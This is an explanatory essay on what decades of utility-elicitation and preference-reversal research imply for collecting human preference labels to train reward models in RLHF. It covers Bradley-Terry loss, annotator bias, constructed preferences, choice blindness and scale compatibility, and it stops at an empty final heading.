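# What utility elicitation teaches about collecting human preference feedback for AI

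## What do utility elicitation and preference feedback for AI have in common?

Utility elicitation means asking a person structured questions to quantify how much they value different outcomes. It is part of decision analysis, a field that helps people and organizations choose when their goals conflict. Decision analysts have used it for more than fifty years and have learned that the numbers they get depend partly on how they ask the questions.

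Developers of AI chatbots now do something similar on a much larger scale with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show annotators answers from a language model, ask which is better or how good each one is, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the annotators' replies. They then use the reward model's scores to train the chatbot. A quirk in the questioning that would once have skewed one client's decision can therefore affect the behavior of a product with millions of users.

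### The analyst's interview

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, divide the building of a value model into four steps. The decision maker names her objectives. For each one she and the analyst pick an attribute, something they can measure or at least grade. Then come questions that turn levels of each attribute into value, and finally questions about weights. (Where the outcomes are risky, analysts often ask about gambles instead, and the resulting utility function also captures her attitude to risk.) The usual way to put the pieces together is a weighted sum. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) has it in this form:

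V = (v₁ × w₁) + (v₂ × w₂) + …

Each v typically runs from 0 to 100 and the weights w add up to 1.

Take an invented case: a renter with three flats to choose from, who cares only about rent and commuting time.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute | Value of rent | Value of commute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | £1,000 | 55 min | 100 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Middle | £1,100 | 40 min | 75 | 50 | 65.6 |
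| Near | £1,400 | 15 min | 0 | 100 | 37.5 |

The worst level of each attribute scores 0 and the best scores 100. To fill in the commute scale, the analyst asks her for a midpoint, the commute time for which a cut from 55 minutes to that time is worth as much as a further cut to 15. She says 40 minutes, so 40 minutes scores 50. The guide recommends this kind of question because she only has to judge two improvements equal, without producing a value score herself. For rent, each pound saved is worth the same to her.

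To set the weights, the analyst asks her to imagine a flat with the worst rent and the worst commute, and to say which she would move to its best level first. She picks rent. That improvement gets 100 points, and she thinks improving the commute deserves 60. Dividing each by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625 and 0.375, and the middle flat wins narrowly. These are called swing weights because they measure the move from worst to best among these particular flats. They ought to change if the flats do, but people often fail to change them, which analysts call range insensitivity.

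The analyst could have used a different response mode, or way of asking. Examples are choice ("Would you take the far flat or the middle one?"), rating ("How good is each flat from 0 to 100?") and matching ("What rent would make the near flat exactly as good as the far one?"). The model above predicts an answer of £1,240 to the matching question.

Analysts also have time to check their results. The UK government guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* describes a procedure in which the people whose judgments count debate the scores in a workshop of at least half a day, then test whether the ranking changes under different weights. In the guide's example, raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% and lowering two others moves the second-placed option into first, by 83 points to 82.5.

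### From clicks to a reward model

An annotator's session is much shorter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker Nvidia collected its largest public set of preference data. The annotator reads a conversation and two candidate answers, then picks one of six options running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The annotator can't choose a tie but can declare neither answer valid. The annotator then justifies the choice in one or two sentences. Three to five annotators judge each pair. Nvidia keeps the three judgments closest together, discards the pair if those three differ by more than two points, and otherwise averages them.

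The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for any answer to any prompt. To connect scores with choices, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that the annotator prefers A is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chance, so the zero point is arbitrary, as in the renter's value model.

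Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the model scores A 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator picks A and 1.31 when the annotator picks B. The correction to the scores is larger when the annotator picks B.

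The renter in the interview stated how strongly she felt about each swing, whereas the Bradley-Terry model estimates strength from how lopsided the choices are. If 95% of annotators prefer A, the fitted gap is about 3, whether their preference is mild or intense. Many collection forms do ask "how much better?", but Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that developers have commonly reduced even eight-point answers to a binary signal before training. Meta's Llama 2 team added a term for the strength of preference. The Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing returns, as Lambert recounts in *Lecture 2*.

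The data are also sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modeling with a public leaderboard on which 130 chatbots had been compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons each. An answer in a reward-model dataset is typically compared with only one other answer, once. The reward model therefore has to generalize from features that many answers share, and it learns to give higher scores for any feature that tends to accompany winning, whether or not that feature is why the answers won.

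Ratings call for a different loss. If an annotator gives an answer the rating s, the model pays the squared error:

loss = (r − s)²

Under squared-error loss, predicting 3.2 for an answer rated 4 gives a loss of 0.64, and the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average rating. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate each of two answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then compare the answers. This let them test squared-error loss and Bradley-Terry loss on the same material. Their reward model for helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, against 91.5 to 92.7 for Bradley-Terry versions trained from scratch, so the choice of loss mattered little there. In their early experiments, converting ratings into comparisons by subtraction worked poorly. They suspect that rating answers one at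 a time sets up different expectations from ranking them, and point out that two answers can both deserve a 3 while one is still preferable.

Developers then put the score to work. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot produces n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself so as to maximize

average r − β × KL(new chatbot ‖ original chatbot)

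where KL measures how far the chatbot's output probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the price of moving. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which is why Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to get the order right and little else. With the penalty in place, the size of the gaps matters too, because the chatbot trades score against drift.

### Procedure invariance

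Both procedures assume procedure invariance, which requires that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order, although this assumption does not appear in either formula.

If the renter answers the matching question with £1,150 instead of £1,240, the implied weight on rent is 0.73, and the far flat now wins by 72.7 to 68.2. The renter and the flats are the same, and both questions were legitimate. The analyst can treat either answer as *the* preference only by assuming that the way of asking makes no difference, but here it changed which flat won.

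Reward modeling needs this assumption in more places. Developers assume that different ways of asking measure the same underlying r when they pool comparisons from one dataset with ratings from another, or when they mix data from a form that allows ties with data from one that forbids them. They need the assumption even with a single interface, because annotators judge answers side by side, while most users will read only one.

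The classical justification for a single score is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labeling, shift with framing and can be circular. That may be too harsh, since the model only has to be a useful approximation. But procedure invariance is a more basic requirement than the axioms, because without it we can't infer preferences from people's answers. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt doubt that inference when they describe value functions as more "constructed" than "elicited".

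### Why more labels do not settle it

Annotators are inconsistent. A large enough dataset averages out the random error in their answers, but it doesn't reduce bias, because bias is systematic.

Suppose B is slightly the better answer, and annotators unaffected by the interface would pick A 45% of the time. Suppose also that the side-by-side display makes A's extra length look like thoroughness, which raises that rate to 55%. With 100 independent labels, the observed share will typically land within about five points of 55%, and A will win the majority roughly five times in six. With 10,000 labels, the share will typically land within half a point of 55%, and A will win practically every time, because more labels reduce the random error but not the bias. The Bradley-Terry estimate of A's lead over B comes out at +0.2 when it should be −0.2.

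Random error still does some harm. Careless clicking pulls every preference rate toward 50% and shrinks the gaps between scores, though on average it doesn't change their order. Bias is damaging only when it favors some answers over others. If every annotator rates every answer one point too high, for example, the ranking stays the same.

Filtering for agreement, like averaging, doesn't remove a bias that all the annotators share, because the shared bias makes them agree. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.489 in the raw data. Keeping the three closest judgments and dropping contested pairs raised it to 0.878. Part of that increase comes from removing careless work, and part comes simply from keeping the judgments that agree. Asking the same people again doesn't expose a stable bias either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026),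 ten people preferred the same answer three days later in 68% of 75 comparisons, but choices that a stable bias caused both times would count toward the 68%.

Investigators can measure bias in answers to factual questions directly by comparing them with the truth, but they have no known correct answers to compare stated preferences with. They can instead ask in a second way and see whether the pattern persists. If it disappears, it was probably an elicitation artifact, caused by how the question was asked rather than by what the person values.

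### How developers collect feedback in 2026

Most large-scale pipelines still rely mainly on binary choices, according to the August 2026 survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*. Public datasets are more varied. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, in which about a quarter of the judgments are ties. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses two datasets in which people answered quite different questions.

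| Dataset | What the annotator does | Who answers | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Compares two answers, no ties | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, through two vendors | Wang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Rates each answer from 1 to 5, then compares | Three to five vendor annotators per pair | Wang and colleagues |
| MultiPref | Compares two answers, ties allowed | 227 people; half the judgments come from holders of relevant graduate degrees | *ResponseRank* |
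| PRISM | Rates each answer from 1 to 100 | The users who wrote the prompts | *What do Reward Models Memorize?* |
| Community Alignment | Picks the best of four | The users who wrote the prompts | *What do Reward Models Memorize?* |

Much less is public about the data behind commercial chatbots. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. A small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks. Labs normally keep their instructions to annotators private; OpenAI's 2022 instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, are a rare exception. Lambert calls the design of the interface "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied the effects of small changes to it. Decision analysts will find this the most surprising part, because their field has studied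 such effects for decades.

Human annotators also no longer provide all of the feedback. Lambert's *Lecture 7* estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from an AI judge (a language model in the annotator's place) costs less than a cent. AI feedback has become the default in much of the field, though leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In mathematics and programming, developers can often skip preferences and reward an answer for being correct or passing tests. Wang and colleagues' *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives an engaging story as an example of something such checks can't grade. For some tasks between these extremes, developers use rubrics. A language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt, often with weights, and an AI judge scores answers against it. A weighted rubric resembles the renter's weighted sum,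 but the language model writes it without interviewing anyone about their preferences.

Lambert describes the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown, and repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about it, that human data is high-noise and low-bias while AI data is low-noise and high-bias. The rule is right that human data is noisy, but the low bias is an assumption, and the record of utility elicitation gives good reason to doubt it.

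## Do annotators have preferences before they are asked?

When researchers call a pattern in annotators' answers an elicitation artifact, they assume that the annotators have real preferences that the question distorted. Psychologists have argued for decades about how often that is true. If people already have preferences before they are asked, a better question should measure those preferences more accurately. But if they form preferences while answering, a different question may produce a different preference, and the developer has to decide which one to train on.

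### Finding values or building them

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, uses an old joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate the disagreement over whether people have values before they are asked. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The third umpire represents the view that asking the question helps to create the value. The other two represent the view that the value already existed and could be measured, perhaps inaccurately, as a thermometer measures body temperature.

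Slovic argues that when options are complex or unfamiliar, people work out their preferences on the spot, perhaps by letting the most important attribute decide or by starting from a convenient number and adjusting it. Economists have traditionally assumed instead that people already have a complete ranking of their options and pick the highest.

His main evidence is that people often choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. In one experiment he reviews, 90% of these reversals came from a failure of procedure invariance, meaning that the preference people expressed depended on how they were asked, and only 10% came from circular preferences. Most involved overpricing the long shot, and careless answering alone wouldn't lean so heavily one way. But this doesn't quite establish that people build their preferences when asked, because a person with a firm preference could still misreport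 it whenever she has to name a price. The reversals show that choosing and pricing don't both measure the same value accurately, but they don't show whether this is because a measure is biased or because there was no value to measure.

Whether annotators have preferences before they are asked probably depends on the topic. Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1991 that people are most likely to have values they can articulate on matters that are familiar, personally important and simple in their consequences. In *Poorly Thought-Out Values*, an older chapter reissued in 2019, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein warn that people's values on complex, unfamiliar issues may be incoherent, and that even careful questioning may not fix this. An annotator who cooks can probably say which of two recipes he'd rather follow, but he may never have considered whether a chatbot should comfort a grieving user before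 suggesting a therapist.

In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson argue that people work out their preferences by searching their memories, and that the wording of a question affects what they recall. This is a middle position between forming a preference from scratch each time and consulting a fixed ranking. People asked to pick a CD first recall what they like about each one, while people asked to reject one start with what they dislike. Whatever comes to mind first makes competing memories harder to retrieve. Answering a question can also have lasting effects. Weber and Johnson cite research in which asking people once whether they intended to buy a computer raised purchases over the following months by about a third. An annotator's earlier judgments may therefore influence later ones.

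If elicitation partly builds preferences, the analyst is partly responsible for the result. Slovic quotes the advice that survey designers should work as architects rather than archaeologists, and Payne, Bettman and Schkade later proposed a "building code" for constructing preferences. AI developers already help construct preferences when they write annotation guidelines. An instruction to put accuracy above friendliness will probably make labels more consistent, but the labels will then reflect the developer's priorities as well as the annotator's. This is reasonable as long as nobody describes the labels as simply what people prefer.

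### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported evidence that some people may have no preference at all on policy questions they answer. He used interviews that asked the same Americans the same questions, usually about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people gave answers on the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from coin flips. He estimated from voting records that 18 in 20 members of Congress would do so.

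Converse concluded that the public contained two main groups, one with fixed opinions and one answering at random. Answers in the second interview predicted those in the third no better than answers in the first did, as they should have if opinions had drifted gradually. On a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, Converse's two-group model fit almost perfectly, and fewer than 20% of people appeared to have a real opinion. Researchers now call the random answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

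If 30% of people have fixed opinions and the rest flip coins, 65% will give the same answer twice, which matches Converse's 13 in 20. The repeat rate would also be 65% if each person leaned toward one side and gave that answer about 77% of the time, and the first interview would still predict the third as well as the second does. The answers are clearly unstable, but these patterns don't show that people have no opinion at all. Converse also found that people who had brought up a topic unprompted gave much more stable answers about it, which makes it hard to blame the instability on the questions alone.

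In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose sorting annotators' responses by how much preference lies behind them. They accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, and they expect non-attitudes mostly where annotators judge things like political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support. They also note that survey results change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". Nvidia's form has no equivalent option and doesn't allow ties.

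### How preferences settle

People do learn what they like. In one experiment in Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), 39 students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens that differed in price, capacity and power. They then rated all six ovens used in the study. A choice counted as a violation if the student later rated the chosen oven below another in the same set. The violation rate fell from 60% in the first six choices to 49% in the last six, even though the students were choosing faster.

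This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. Picking at random from three ovens would produce violations about 67% of the time, so the students began close to chance and ended still nearer to chance than to consistency. The later choices were also made closer in time to the ratings, which could explain some of the improvement. Some violations may also reflect the difference between choosing and rating, since the measure compares the two.

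In another experiment, they tested what kind of experience helps. Each of 84 students first either read descriptions of a set of annoying noises, listened to them, made easy choices between them or made hard ones. In the easy choices, one noise was as loud and as long as the other but paid less. The hard choices involved trade-offs between discomfort and pay. All the students then made 45 hard choices among new noises, heard each noise they picked, and finally rated them all.

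Students who started with easy choices were more confident in their later choices than those who started with hard ones, but no more consistent. Hoeffler and Ariely also conclude that hard choices produced more stable preferences, but that conclusion is weakly supported, because their planned comparisons of total violations found no significant differences between the groups. The gap between confidence and consistency is the more useful result.

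Some preference changes that look like learning also fade. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) asked students to rate features of jobs before choosing between two offers, just after choosing, and again later. While choosing, students came to like the features of their preferred job more and those of the other job less. A week later, these ratings had returned to their original levels, and in a second experiment three out of four groups returned to baseline within about 15 minutes. The importance students gave to the areas where their chosen job was worse recovered more slowly. It fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, and had risen only to 4.75 after a week.

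The students' choices generally agreed with their initial preferences, so choosing exaggerated those preferences without reversing them. For AI feedback, this suggests trusting "A is better" more than "A is *much* better" when the annotator gives both in the same click. However, the jobs were imaginary and nothing was at stake, and Simon and colleagues expect more lasting changes when the attributes are unfamiliar.

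New annotators' early labels deserve less trust. A developer could set aside the first batch, and should include difficult comparisons in annotator training, because practicing only on obvious ones may make people more confident without making them more consistent. Experienced annotators should be more consistent, at least on trade-offs they see often, such as brevity against detail. But someone who has made a thousand coding comparisons may still be new to questions about medical ethics.

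Practice can also make annotators consistent in the wrong way, such as by teaching them to pick the longer answer every time. Slovic reports that economists finally eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Most annotators get little natural feedback because the answer they pick doesn't affect them afterward. A vendor could supply feedback and penalties by scoring annotators against an answer key, but they would then learn to match the key.

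### Fifty annotators and a switched answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators more directly, using a method from earlier psychology experiments. In those experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. They noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases, and many then explained a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

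Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each saw 20 pairs of AI answers from a public Anthropic dataset and picked the better answer in each pair. On ten of the 20 trials, Wu then showed them a single answer on a new page, told them it was the one they had selected, and asked why. On four of those ten, it was the answer they had rejected. The page had no A or B label or side-by-side view that could reveal the switch.

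The 50 participants each faced four switches, for a total of 200. They objected to 18 of the switches (9%), and 39 people missed all four of theirs. Wu used language models to sort the written justifications by which answer they described, and checked the results by hand.

| What the justification did | Number of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
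| Described the switched answer | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only vague praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

In 42 cases, people defended the switched answer. One participant, choosing between explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, had picked the one that linked the name to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer instead, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

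But in 69 cases, people gave reasons that fit the answer they had really chosen. Excluding vague replies and open objections, 62% of the justifications pointed to the original choice. These people apparently remembered what they had liked about it and may barely have read the new page. Eleven people objected to the switch at least once. Another nine described it in a questionnaire afterward but had not objected at the time, and paid participants have good reasons not to.

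Wu considers silent noticing irrelevant in practice, because an annotator who doesn't object leaves the same corrupted label behind. That would be right if annotation platforms switched people's answers, but an ordinary platform records the click, which in this experiment came before the switch. A missed switch shows that an annotator failed to check the page against her memory, not that she had no reason for clicking. She could have had an excellent reason and then skimmed the page, and someone who clicked at random could have noticed that the text had changed.

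Wu would have needed to show people the same pairs again to find out whether the original choices were arbitrary. The study didn't measure this test-retest agreement, which Wu lists as future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close calls, but two people with firm, opposite tastes would also disagree.

The experiment is much better evidence about justifications than about choices. A developer might hope to use written justifications, like those Nvidia collects, to weed out thoughtless clicks. In Wu's data, justifications written after unnoticed switches looked like genuine ones in length and in the time people took to write them. (Wu also ran separate experiments on AI judges and on reward models trained with deliberately corrupted labels.)

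### When a variable choice still shows a preference

Suppose an annotator does change her answer from one occasion to the next. Defenders of the standard approach can reply that she has a weak preference, and that her choices reveal how weak. This is the idea behind random-utility models, in which each option's appeal has a fixed part and a part that fluctuates:

appeal of A = v_A + e_A

The annotator picks whichever option appeals more at that moment. Under a standard assumption about how the random term e is distributed, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula. If she picks A on 75% of occasions, the fitted gap v_A − v_B is about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right reading when different legitimate considerations come to mind at different times. For example, she may value both warmth and brevity but think of warmth more often.

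They give two exceptions: people who have no preference to reveal, and choices that vary with things the reward model shouldn't learn, such as wording or presentation order. But a 75% majority for A can arise in any of these ways. In the invented cases below, "reversed" means A and B swap places on the screen.

| Who is answering | Picks A | Same answer twice, same display | Picks A, display reversed |
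|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans toward A, 75 to 25 | 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Three-quarters firmly prefer A, the rest firmly prefer B | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Half firmly prefer A, half flip a coin | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Nobody has a preference, but A's position attracts 75% of clicks | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to one click per person gives A the same lead of 1.1 in every row. In the first three rows, the resulting order is defensible. The coin-flippers split evenly, so they shrink A's lead without changing the ranking. In the last row, the lead is entirely an artifact, yet the repeat rate is the same as for people with a real but weak preference.

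The random-utility reply therefore holds when people have at least some leaning, the fluctuations come from considerations that ought to count, and nothing in the interface consistently favors one answer. The last condition is most likely to fail when people have no opinion, because they are more likely to click on whatever looks longer, comes first or sounds more confident than to choose at random. Their answers then stop canceling out.

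## Why do choosing, rating and matching give different answers?

People give different answers when the response mode changes, for example from choosing to rating, even if they say they have strong preferences. Psychologists first showed this with gambles and have since proposed several explanations, which lead to different predictions about AI feedback.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

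Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose between pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They had chosen the likely small win about half the time, but they usually priced the long shot higher. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the likely win.

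In later studies, most people chose the bet they were more likely to win. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports that 71% of people chose an 8/9 chance of $4 over a 1/9 chance of $40, but 67% put a higher price on the $40 bet.

Carelessness doesn't explain why people choose one bet but price the other higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled students as each having a single ranking of the bets but sometimes making mistakes when choosing or pricing. The best-fitting version of this model predicts that the two kinds of inconsistency are equally common. But students chose the likely win and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

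The students also marked how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 to 4. When they chose the bet more likely to win, the average was 3.06 if the prices they later gave also favored that bet, and 3.10 if the prices favored the other one. If annotators are similar, someone who marks a response "much better" might still favor the other response when asked a different question.

In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for money after lengthy instructions, and most still reversed at least once. The experimenters then tried to talk 11 of them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only after learning that someone could repeatedly take their money by selling them the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the likely win they preferred, and buying that back at their low price. Two refused to change anything.

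The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding in 1979. As Slovic recounts, they tested 13 possible objections, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, and still found reversals. But the 73% figure doesn't estimate how often preferences reverse in general, because Lichtenstein and Slovic designed each pair so that one bet had the higher probability of winning and the other had the larger payoff.

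### Scale compatibility

One explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute gets more weight when it is in the same units as the response. A gamble's prize and its selling price are both in dollars, so the prize should matter more when people set a price for the gamble than when they choose between gambles.

Slovic, Griffin and Tversky, in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, tested this idea on 77 Stanford students. Each student saw the 1986 market value, in dollars, and the 1987 profit rank of 12 large companies. Half the students predicted each company's 1987 market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by that value, so both groups were predicting the same thing in different units. The most accurate student would win $75.

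The researchers estimated how much each fact contributed to the average predictions. The dollar figure had a relative weight of .64 when students predicted dollars and .32 when they predicted ranks. This difference also changed the order of the companies. In 21 pairs, one company had the higher 1986 value and the other had the better profit rank. Students predicting dollars put the company with the higher value ahead 72% of the time, compared with 39% for students predicting ranks. For example, the average dollar prediction was higher for Chevron than for Dow Chemical, but the average predicted rank was better for Dow.

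These predictions had right answers, so scale compatibility can distort factual judgments as well as tastes.

The students might have started from the dollar figure they were shown and adjusted it too little, which would be a form of anchoring. To check, Slovic and colleagues asked participants to predict how students would do in a history course from a letter grade in one course and a class rank in another. Participants put the student with the better letter grade ahead 58% of the time when they predicted a grade and 42% of the time when they predicted a class rank. Another 78 participants saw pairs of students and only had to pick who would do better. Those picking the higher future grade favored the student with the better letter grade 56% of the time, and those picking the higher future rank did so 49% of the time.

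Nobody in the choice version had to produce a number, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. It may still be a large part of it, since the gap shrank from 16 points to 7. (The two groups came from different universities, so the comparison is rough.)

A simple model shows how scale compatibility could reverse a preference between bets. Suppose people prefer the bet with the higher value of

log P + k × log X

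where P is the chance of winning, X is the prize and k is the weight on the prize. A sure payment has P = 1, so the payment that is exactly as good as the bet is

X × P^(1/k)

As an example with invented values, someone might have k = 0.7 when choosing between two bets from the experiments and k = 1 when pricing them.

| Bet | Cash value when choosing | Cash value when pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 35/36 chance of $4 | $3.84 | $3.89 |
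| 11/36 chance of $16 | $2.94 | $4.89 |

The likely win hardly changes in value because its probability is close to 1, but the long shot gains almost $2 and overtakes it. The order flips when k passes about 0.83, so people reverse their preference only if their k is below that level in one task and above it in the other. When researchers fitted this model to the answers of 179 people, k was higher in pricing than in choice for 87% of them.

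If reversals happen because prices and prizes are both in dollars, prizes other than money should reduce them. When Slovic and colleagues used prizes such as cinema passes and a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. People chose the likely win about as often for money (63%) as for other prizes (66%), but the share who priced it higher rose from 33% to 54%. The drop in reversals therefore came mainly from the prices, as scale compatibility predicts. The remaining reversals may have come from people converting the prizes into dollars.

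### Prominence

Scale compatibility doesn't explain everything. In another experiment by Slovic and colleagues, 200 students judged 12 pairs of bets in several ways. In the matching tasks, they filled in a missing number, such as the chance of winning $125 that would be as good as a 33/36 chance of winning $50. Each student filled in either probabilities or payoffs.

| Response mode | Answers favoring the likely win |
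|---|---|
| Choosing between the bets | 76% |
| Matching on probability | 73% |
| Matching on payoff | 49% |
| Pricing each bet | 37% |

Filling in a probability draws people's attention to probability, which favors the likely win, while filling in a payoff favors the long shot. The likely win was favored in 73% of responses when people filled in a probability and 49% when they filled in a payoff. A choice uses neither scale, so if scale compatibility were the only effect, the figure for choices should fall between these two, but it was 76%.

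The researchers concluded that choices must also have a bias, the prominence effect, which gives the most important attribute more weight in choice than in matching. In these bets, that attribute would be the chance of winning.

The clearest example is a road-safety problem in Tversky, Sattath and Slovic's *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). Program X saved more lives than program Y but cost more per life saved. When people chose between them, 67% picked X. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Anyone who filled in a cost for X below its actual $55 million considered X too expensive, so they should choose Y. Only 4% of the preferences inferred this way favored X.

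Tversky and colleagues suggest that people use different strategies for choosing and matching. When choosing, people can pick the option that is better on whatever matters most, which is easy to do and to defend. Matching requires them to decide how much money a life is worth. This is called strategy compatibility because each type of question encourages reasoning that suits it.

Having a good reason for a choice may matter as much as having an easy rule for making it. In an experiment that Slovic describes, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. This reversal appeared in 41% of participants. The researchers had expected it, because cleaner air is the nobler choice and computers have familiar prices.

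Ratings give results between those of choosing and matching. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, compared several response modes using options with two attributes, such as price and quality. People favored the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when choosing or saying how strongly they preferred one option, less often when rating, and least often when matching or giving cash values. In these decisions without risk, prominence had a much stronger effect than scale compatibility.

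The result for strength of preference implies that asking raters how much better one AI answer is than another, as Nvidia does, probably doesn't avoid the prominence effect.

Ratings can also weight attributes differently from matching. In *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999) asked students about medical treatments that differed in effectiveness and pain relief. When the outcomes were certain, effectiveness had 1.85 times the weight of pain relief in matching and 4.25 times in ratings. The group had only 16 students, and the researchers had to exclude four of them from the rating analysis. Across the whole experiment, the average ratio in matching ranged from 1.35 to 3.47 depending on which number the students had to fill in, so matching wasn't a neutral standard either.

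### Joint and separate evaluation

In most of the gambling experiments, people chose between bets side by side but priced them one at a time. Their answers could therefore differ because of how the bets were presented rather than because choosing differs from pricing.

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) studied how people's valuations depend on whether they see options together or separately. In an example from this research, retold in Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), people valued secondhand dictionaries. One had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those who saw the new-looking one gave a higher value on average. People who saw both valued the larger one more.

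Few people know how many entries a dictionary should have, so "10,000 entries" means little to them until they see "20,000" next to it, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Hsee hypothesized that attributes that are hard to judge alone matter more to people when they see the options together. Both groups gave the same kind of answer, so neither the units of the response nor the switch from valuing to choosing can explain this reversal.

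A later experiment by Hsee (1998) comes close to showing which of two conflicting preferences is right. When people judged two dinnerware sets separately, they preferred one with 24 intact pieces to one with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When they saw the sets together, they preferred the larger one. Here the side-by-side judgment looks better, since nobody loses by getting seven extra intact pieces.

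But a side-by-side display can also exaggerate a difference that nobody would notice later. A shopper comparing two televisions may pay extra for a slightly sharper picture, then watch that television for years with no other beside it. The later *General Evaluability Theory* extends the idea to cases where people mispredict how much they or others will respond to such differences.

Researchers disagree about how much of the original gambling result comes from the way the gambles were displayed. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* describes experiments in which people's preferences between safer and riskier gambles depended on whether they saw the gambles together or separately, not on whether they chose or set prices. This finding directly challenges scale compatibility.

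An earlier experiment by Slovic and colleagues suggests that judging options separately doesn't cause the reversals. Students chose between delayed payments, such as $1,600 in 18 months or $2,500 in five years, and also priced each one. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but priced it higher only 25% of the time. A new group of 184 students rated each payment from 0 to 20 instead of pricing it. They chose the earlier payment 75% of the time and rated it higher 76% of the time. If judging options separately had caused the reversals, the ratings should have disagreed with the choices too.

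These results may conflict less than they appear to. Dollars and years are both easy to understand alone, so Hsee's hypothesis gives little reason to expect a reversal between separate ratings and choices for options described in those units. The display and the response probably both matter, to degrees that depend on the options.

### Predictions for AI answers

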